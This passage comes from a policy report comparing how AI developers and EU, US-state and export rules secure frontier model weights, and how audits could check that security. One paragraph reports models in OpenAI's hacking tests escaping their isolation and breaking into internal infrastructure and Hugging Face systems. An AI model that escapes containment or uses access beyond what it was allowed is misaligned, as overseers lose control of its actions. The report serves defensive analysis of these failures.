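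In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built small prototypes and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes mainly tested how much isolation would slow down work, and Anthropic did little on the physical security to go with it. It also added goals to its roadmap for physical security and for the platforms its models run on, because it is building its own data centres and using more bare-metal servers. When Anthropic owns the building, a cloud company's staff are no longer potential thieves, but Anthropic has to provide the guards and check the firmware itself.

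Some ideas have no public date. In February, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. In April it chose two projects, the isolated environment and a way to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The second helps detect a tampered model but does not stop anyone from copying the weights.

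Outside checks on Anthropic are limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its security works. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an outside review. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic is working towards outside review of other reports, but is required to get one only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. Under Anthropic's policy, a senior officer reviews major deployment contracts with partners for consistency with the policy.

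### OpenAI's controls without levels

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. For High models it requires layered defences, limited access, continuous monitoring and regular third-party audits. It mentions adversaries inside and outside the company but doesn't say how skilled or well funded they might be, and it assigns no RAND security level. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that nobody can evaluate a company's security from principles like these. This seems fair, because a company could apply every control on the list and still be anywhere from SL2 to SL4, depending on how well it applied them.

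The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk did not meaningfully increase. Like Anthropic's two lists, this provision makes part of the promise depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached that level. The company said it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, including stronger encryption and protection of the weights. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI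 was rewriting the framework. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as its first at the Critical level, and it isn't clear that the rewrite was finished by then.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident that began during the company's own hacking tests. Models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The account does not mention stolen weights, but it shows that OpenAI's internal boundaries failed against an attacker with a model's skills. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and stronger access controls for Astra's checkpoints. These measures protect stored copies of the model.

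OpenAI covers its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In it, the company says it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and restricts outbound data from the environments where models run. The framework does not mention encryption or confidential computing for weights in use, but its list of protections is explicitly incomplete, so OpenAI may use either. It describes access controls and inspections for the physical security of "hosting infrastructure", which could include rented sites, but has no separate rules for cloud companies.

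### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends security roughly at SL2 for models that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Outsiders can look up which attackers each level should stop, so this is the easiest of the four policies to interpret.

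Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are modest for dangerous models. SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3, which applies to models that help with similar weapons, covers criminal groups and some insiders. Google DeepMind also presents its levels only as recommendations, and notes that one company's security benefits society much less if other developers don't match it.

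xAI, now SpaceXAI, made a short promise in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That names an attacker clearly and leaves out states, but the category is very broad. It could mean one skilled hacker or a large criminal organisation with inside help, which RAND would put at different levels.

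| Developer | Attackers | RAND level | Rented machines and partners | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers; ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state programmes | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Says ASL-3 applies in every cloud; an officer reviews major contracts | Yearly review of procedures; review of some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Internal and external adversaries, without classes | None | Inspections of hosting sites | Security audits under general industry standards |
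| Google DeepMind | Those that the relevant RAND level should stop | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | No separate public commitment | No regular public audit against the levels |
| xAI | Motivated attackers who are not states | None | No separate public commitment | No regular public audit of weight security |

The lack of rules for rented machines is a substantial gap for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it matters less for Google, which serves Gemini mostly from its own data centres. Much can also depend on a single undefined word, as in the earlier dispute about whether a cloud company's staff are "insiders".

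### The European rules

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act makes no exception for infrastructure owned by someone else, so the duty appears to apply in rented data centres too. However, the duty falls on the developer, which has to bind the cloud company to the necessary requirements by contract. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

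A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A draft from March 2025 used RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version doesn't specify a level. Two developers could therefore comply with very different goals, provided each could defend its choice to the Commission.

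The Code is more specific about measures. An appendix calls for a secure register of all devices and locations where the weights are stored, encryption in storage and transit, and restricted physical access to data centres. For weights in use, it calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". No other legal text discussed here comes as close to covering weights in an accelerator's memory on another company's hardware. But "as appropriate" allows a developer to argue that confidential computing doesn't suit its chips or slows its service too much.

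Automatic scaling would make this register hard to keep current. The developer would need the serving software to update it and have to decide whether a temporary copy in host memory counts as "stored".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the Code, and its table of security measures uses almost the same headings as the appendix. The table doesn't mention a register of locations, but OpenAI may have described one to the Commission, which can see more than the public.

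If someone steals a model's weights, signatories have to send the Commission's AI Office a first report within five days of learning about it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law covers transfers by "internal or external parties", so it applies to transfers by a cloud technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider. It also does not distinguish between owned and rented machines. The weights of a model that customers can use but not download are presumably still "unreleased", since otherwise the law would leave out nearly every commercial model.

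But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer with weak practices could comply by describing them accurately. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the framework more force than a voluntary promise, but may encourage developers to promise less in it. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI (2026) keeps its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a promise before assuming that California can enforce it.

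SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly ran it for a year, the developer might have no duty under this provision to tell anyone in California, although European rules could require a report within days. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised exfiltration as a critical incident whether or not it injures anyone. This would be a clear improvement, because by the time a stolen model had hurt someone, it would probably be too late to contain it.

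New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated theft of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, apparently including its narrower treatment of theft. Developers have only 72 hours to report a theft that qualifies. Like California's law, New York's requires large developers to publish a framework, and it regulates those developers, not the cloud companies that host their models.

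An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors will learn more about weight security if they test the security measures rather than mainly check documents, and if they can enter rented data centres.

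All these laws regulate the developer. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls on governments to also require inference providers, the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. This duty would apply directly to cloud companies, so developers would no longer have to rely only on their contracts with them.

### Export rules

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control for the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but exempted open-weight models. The control was part of a larger rule on AI chips, often called the AI diffusion rule. Developers would have needed a licence to send the controlled weights to many countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allies.

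In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the control, the department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its officials not to enforce it. That left developers without an enforced export control aimed specifically at weights. Other export restrictions, such as those on dealing with blacklisted companies or supporting foreign military projects, can still apply.

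An export control would also serve a different purpose from the security rules. It could stop a developer from placing a copy of the weights in a particular country, which would reduce the number of sites to defend. It would do little to stop a thief, who would ignore the licensing requirement.

### Where the companies stand

The best-known public estimate of developers' security levels comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-led the SL5 Task Force. In a talk published on 30 May 2025, Thiergart said that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few advanced ones might have begun parts of SL4, while some others seemed to be at a much lower level. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and said the information was "not publicly stated anywhere".

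Thiergart's position gave good access to people who would know, but the talk included no scores for individual developers and no list of the measures behind the estimate. According to the talk, some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND's SL2 forbids, so at least some developers still had basic security work to do.

The estimate is 18 months old. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in the same month as the talk, and OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026, so security at the leading companies has probably improved. But attackers using AI have improved too, so meeting RAND's 2024 list for SL3 may now give less protection.

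Outsiders can't check how well a company protects its weights because the details they would need would also help a thief. An intruder could use a map of where the weights are to choose a site, and the exact limit on outbound data to work out how long a theft would take. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason for secrecy, though it also protects them from embarrassment. Anthropic says it removed some details from its public roadmap to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers.

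A developer's security level is also hard to judge from a list of its strong measures. A developer could have excellent encryption and still fall short of SL3 because one old research server holds an unencrypted copy of the weights. Employees might know about that server, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but such reports are a poor substitute for regular inspection.

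### What audits could show

The audits OpenAI cites are useful for basic security. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a working system for managing security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor examines whether the company's chosen controls worked properly over several months. Neither tests whether the company could stop a leading state hacking group. A SOC 2 report can also leave out controls run by a cloud provider, which has its own report, so a reader of the developer's report might learn very little about the building where the weights are stored.

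An audit designed for weights could test their security more directly. The auditor could compare the list of approved copies with the copies on the servers, count the people who can read the weights, and try to send a large file past the egress limit. On rented machines, the auditor would need the cloud company's permission to inspect management controllers and physical access records. The developer would have to secure that right in its contract, preferably before putting the weights on those machines.

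An auditor who checks only a sample of servers can miss the unprotected ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers that hold model weights, and ten of them lack the required protection. An auditor who checks 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten. Checking 250 raises the chance to about 94%. With confidential computing, the key service's log would make it much easier to check every server, though the auditor would still have to search for copies of the weights that can be read without a key.

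The auditor could then publish a short result, such as "SL3 for software attacks, SL2 for insiders", with the date and the sites covered but without the sensitive details. Customers and regulators could use these results to compare developers. Each result would go out of date quickly, since developers release new models and add servers far more often than once a year.
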